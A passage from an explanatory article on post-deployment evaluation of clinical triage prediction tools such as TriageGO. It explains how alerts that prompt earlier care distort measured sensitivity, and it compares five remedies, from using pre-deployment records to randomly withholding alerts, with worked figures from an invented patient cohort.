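In the last row, the tool has saved 180 people but looks worse than useless. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* likewise shows that when hospitals monitor a tool, the error in its measured performance grows as it gets better at improving outcomes. A hospital that watches for a drop in accuracy could therefore switch off a tool because it works.

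The distortion also affects before-and-after studies of nurses. Suppose nurses in the invented department used to put 200 of the 300 ill patients at level 1 or 2, or 67%, and the tool helps them raise that to 220, or 73%. If prompt care then prevents a quarter of those 220 deteriorations, the record will contain 245 deteriorations, 165 of them in patients at level 1 or 2. That is again 67%, so the study would miss the nurses' improvement.

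A prediction can also help bring about its own outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of what researchers call performative prediction, gives the example of a model that predicts a high chance of death for a patient. Doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. A milder version could occur at triage. If a level 1 recommendation led staff to send 40 patients to intensive care when they would have recovered on a ward, the invented tool's sensitivity would rise to 220 / 340, or 65%, and its positive predictive value to 22%.

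*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients this way and still rank them well after deployment. It also shows that a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. If 18% of flagged patients deteriorated before staff saw the flags and 18% still do, the flags haven't changed what happens to them. (TriageGO could still be useful by moving low-risk patients through the department faster, a benefit that the outcomes it predicts would not reveal.)

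The effects of extra testing and earlier treatment on recorded sensitivity can also cancel out. If early care leaves 120 flagged patients with the outcome, and staff never recognise the illness in 40 of the 120 unflagged patients who have it, recorded sensitivity is 120 / (120 + 80), or 60%. This matches the true sensitivity, so a tester would have no reason to suspect either of the two large errors in the record.

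### Five remedies

The remedies differ in which of the two errors they address.

| Remedy | Unequal checking | Prevented outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Use records from before deployment | Removes the tool's influence | Yes |
| Exclude patients whose alerts staff saw | Rarely | Rarely |
| Review a random sample of charts | Yes, if the charts hold enough evidence | No |
| Adjust with causal methods | Only with extra data | Partly |
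| Withhold alerts at random | Removes the tool's influence | Yes |

Records from before deployment are the cheapest option, but using them assumes that patients, treatment and record-keeping have not changed much since. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, those records are now more than ten years old. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes how a model's performance can decay as its data change, and a test on old records cannot detect that decay. Old records are also weak evidence about a version that developers have retrained on later visits. Retraining is risky too, because a model could learn that the patients it used to flag are safe when prompt care kept them well. A hospital that has not yet adopted the tool can get fresh records by first running it without showing clinicians the output.

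Excluding the patients whose alerts staff saw usually fails. If staff saw every alert, the exclusion removes all 1,000 flagged patients from the invented cohort and leaves a sensitivity of 0 out of 120. TriageGO shows a recommendation for every patient, so the exclusion would leave nobody to study. Even if a technical fault had hidden half of the alerts, the remaining patients would give a sensitivity of 90 / 210, or 43%. If the fault struck at random, the tester could recover the correct figure of 60% by counting each remaining flagged patient twice. If nurses had instead chosen which alerts to open, they would probably have opened those of the sickest patients, and counting the other flagged patients twice would not correct the estimate.

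The main drawback of random chart sampling is the time it takes. At 20 minutes a chart, one reading of the 1,450 charts above would take about 480 hours. The method also assumes that a reviewer can recognise the illness in a patient nobody tested. That is reasonable for a death or a transfer to intensive care, but less so for sepsis or a small heart attack. Calling patients a few weeks later, or searching other hospitals' records, would help find those who went home ill.

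Causal adjustment is meant to estimate what would have happened without the alerts. One method, regression discontinuity, compares patients just below and just above the alert threshold. If the threshold is 10%, patients with predicted risks of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost identical, but only the second group sets off an alert. If the recorded outcome rate drops suddenly at the threshold, the alert is probably the cause. TriageGO's 15% threshold for level 1 would suit this method.

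*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) states that the method assumes nobody can deliberately move a patient's score across the threshold. A triage nurse could violate this condition by remeasuring a fast pulse until it slows. The paper also deals with models that change during a study. A patient with a 12% risk might get treatment when the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, and the outcomes of earlier patients may have caused the rise. The proposed framework adjusts for this, but it estimates the effect of assigning a treatment, whether or not the patient received it. At a hospital with TriageGO, that would be the effect of the recommendation, including cases where nurses overrule it.

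Regression discontinuity needs many patients close to the threshold. If 40 of 400 patients just below it deteriorate and 27 of 400 just above it do, the alert seems to prevent about a third of deteriorations, but the difference of 3.3 percentage points has a 95% interval from −0.6 to 7.1 and could be due to chance. To correct the tool's sensitivity, the tester must also assume that alerts prevent the same share of deteriorations in patients far above the threshold. More testing of flagged patients could also hide the benefit by making illness appear more common just above the threshold. Using deaths as the outcome would avoid this problem but would require even more patients.

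Randomised withholding requires the fewest assumptions. The hospital calculates every score but hides the scores of a random group of patients, who then receive usual care. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this as a perpetual or recurring randomised trial. Its objection is that once clinicians rely on a tool, patients without its output may be at risk or receive less than their fair share of care. The paper offers causal inference as an alternative.

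The invented cohort illustrates how much harm withholding alerts could do. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need about 12,300 arrivals in the withheld group, of whom about 370 would be ill. The tool would have flagged about 220 of those 370. If alerts prevent a third of deteriorations among flagged patients, withholding them would lead to about 74 avoidable deteriorations.

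The trial would also measure that benefit, which no test of the tool's accuracy can do. Among patients whose alerts staff see, 2.4% would have the outcome, compared with 3% in the withheld group. The comparison is fair only if reviewers check both groups equally thoroughly and nurses treat a patient with a hidden score as they would have before the tool existed. A nurse who relies on the recommendation may look less carefully when it is missing, which would exaggerate the benefit. A hospital introducing TriageGO could reduce this problem and the ethical one by randomising in the first few months, before staff rely on the tool and while nobody there knows whether it helps.
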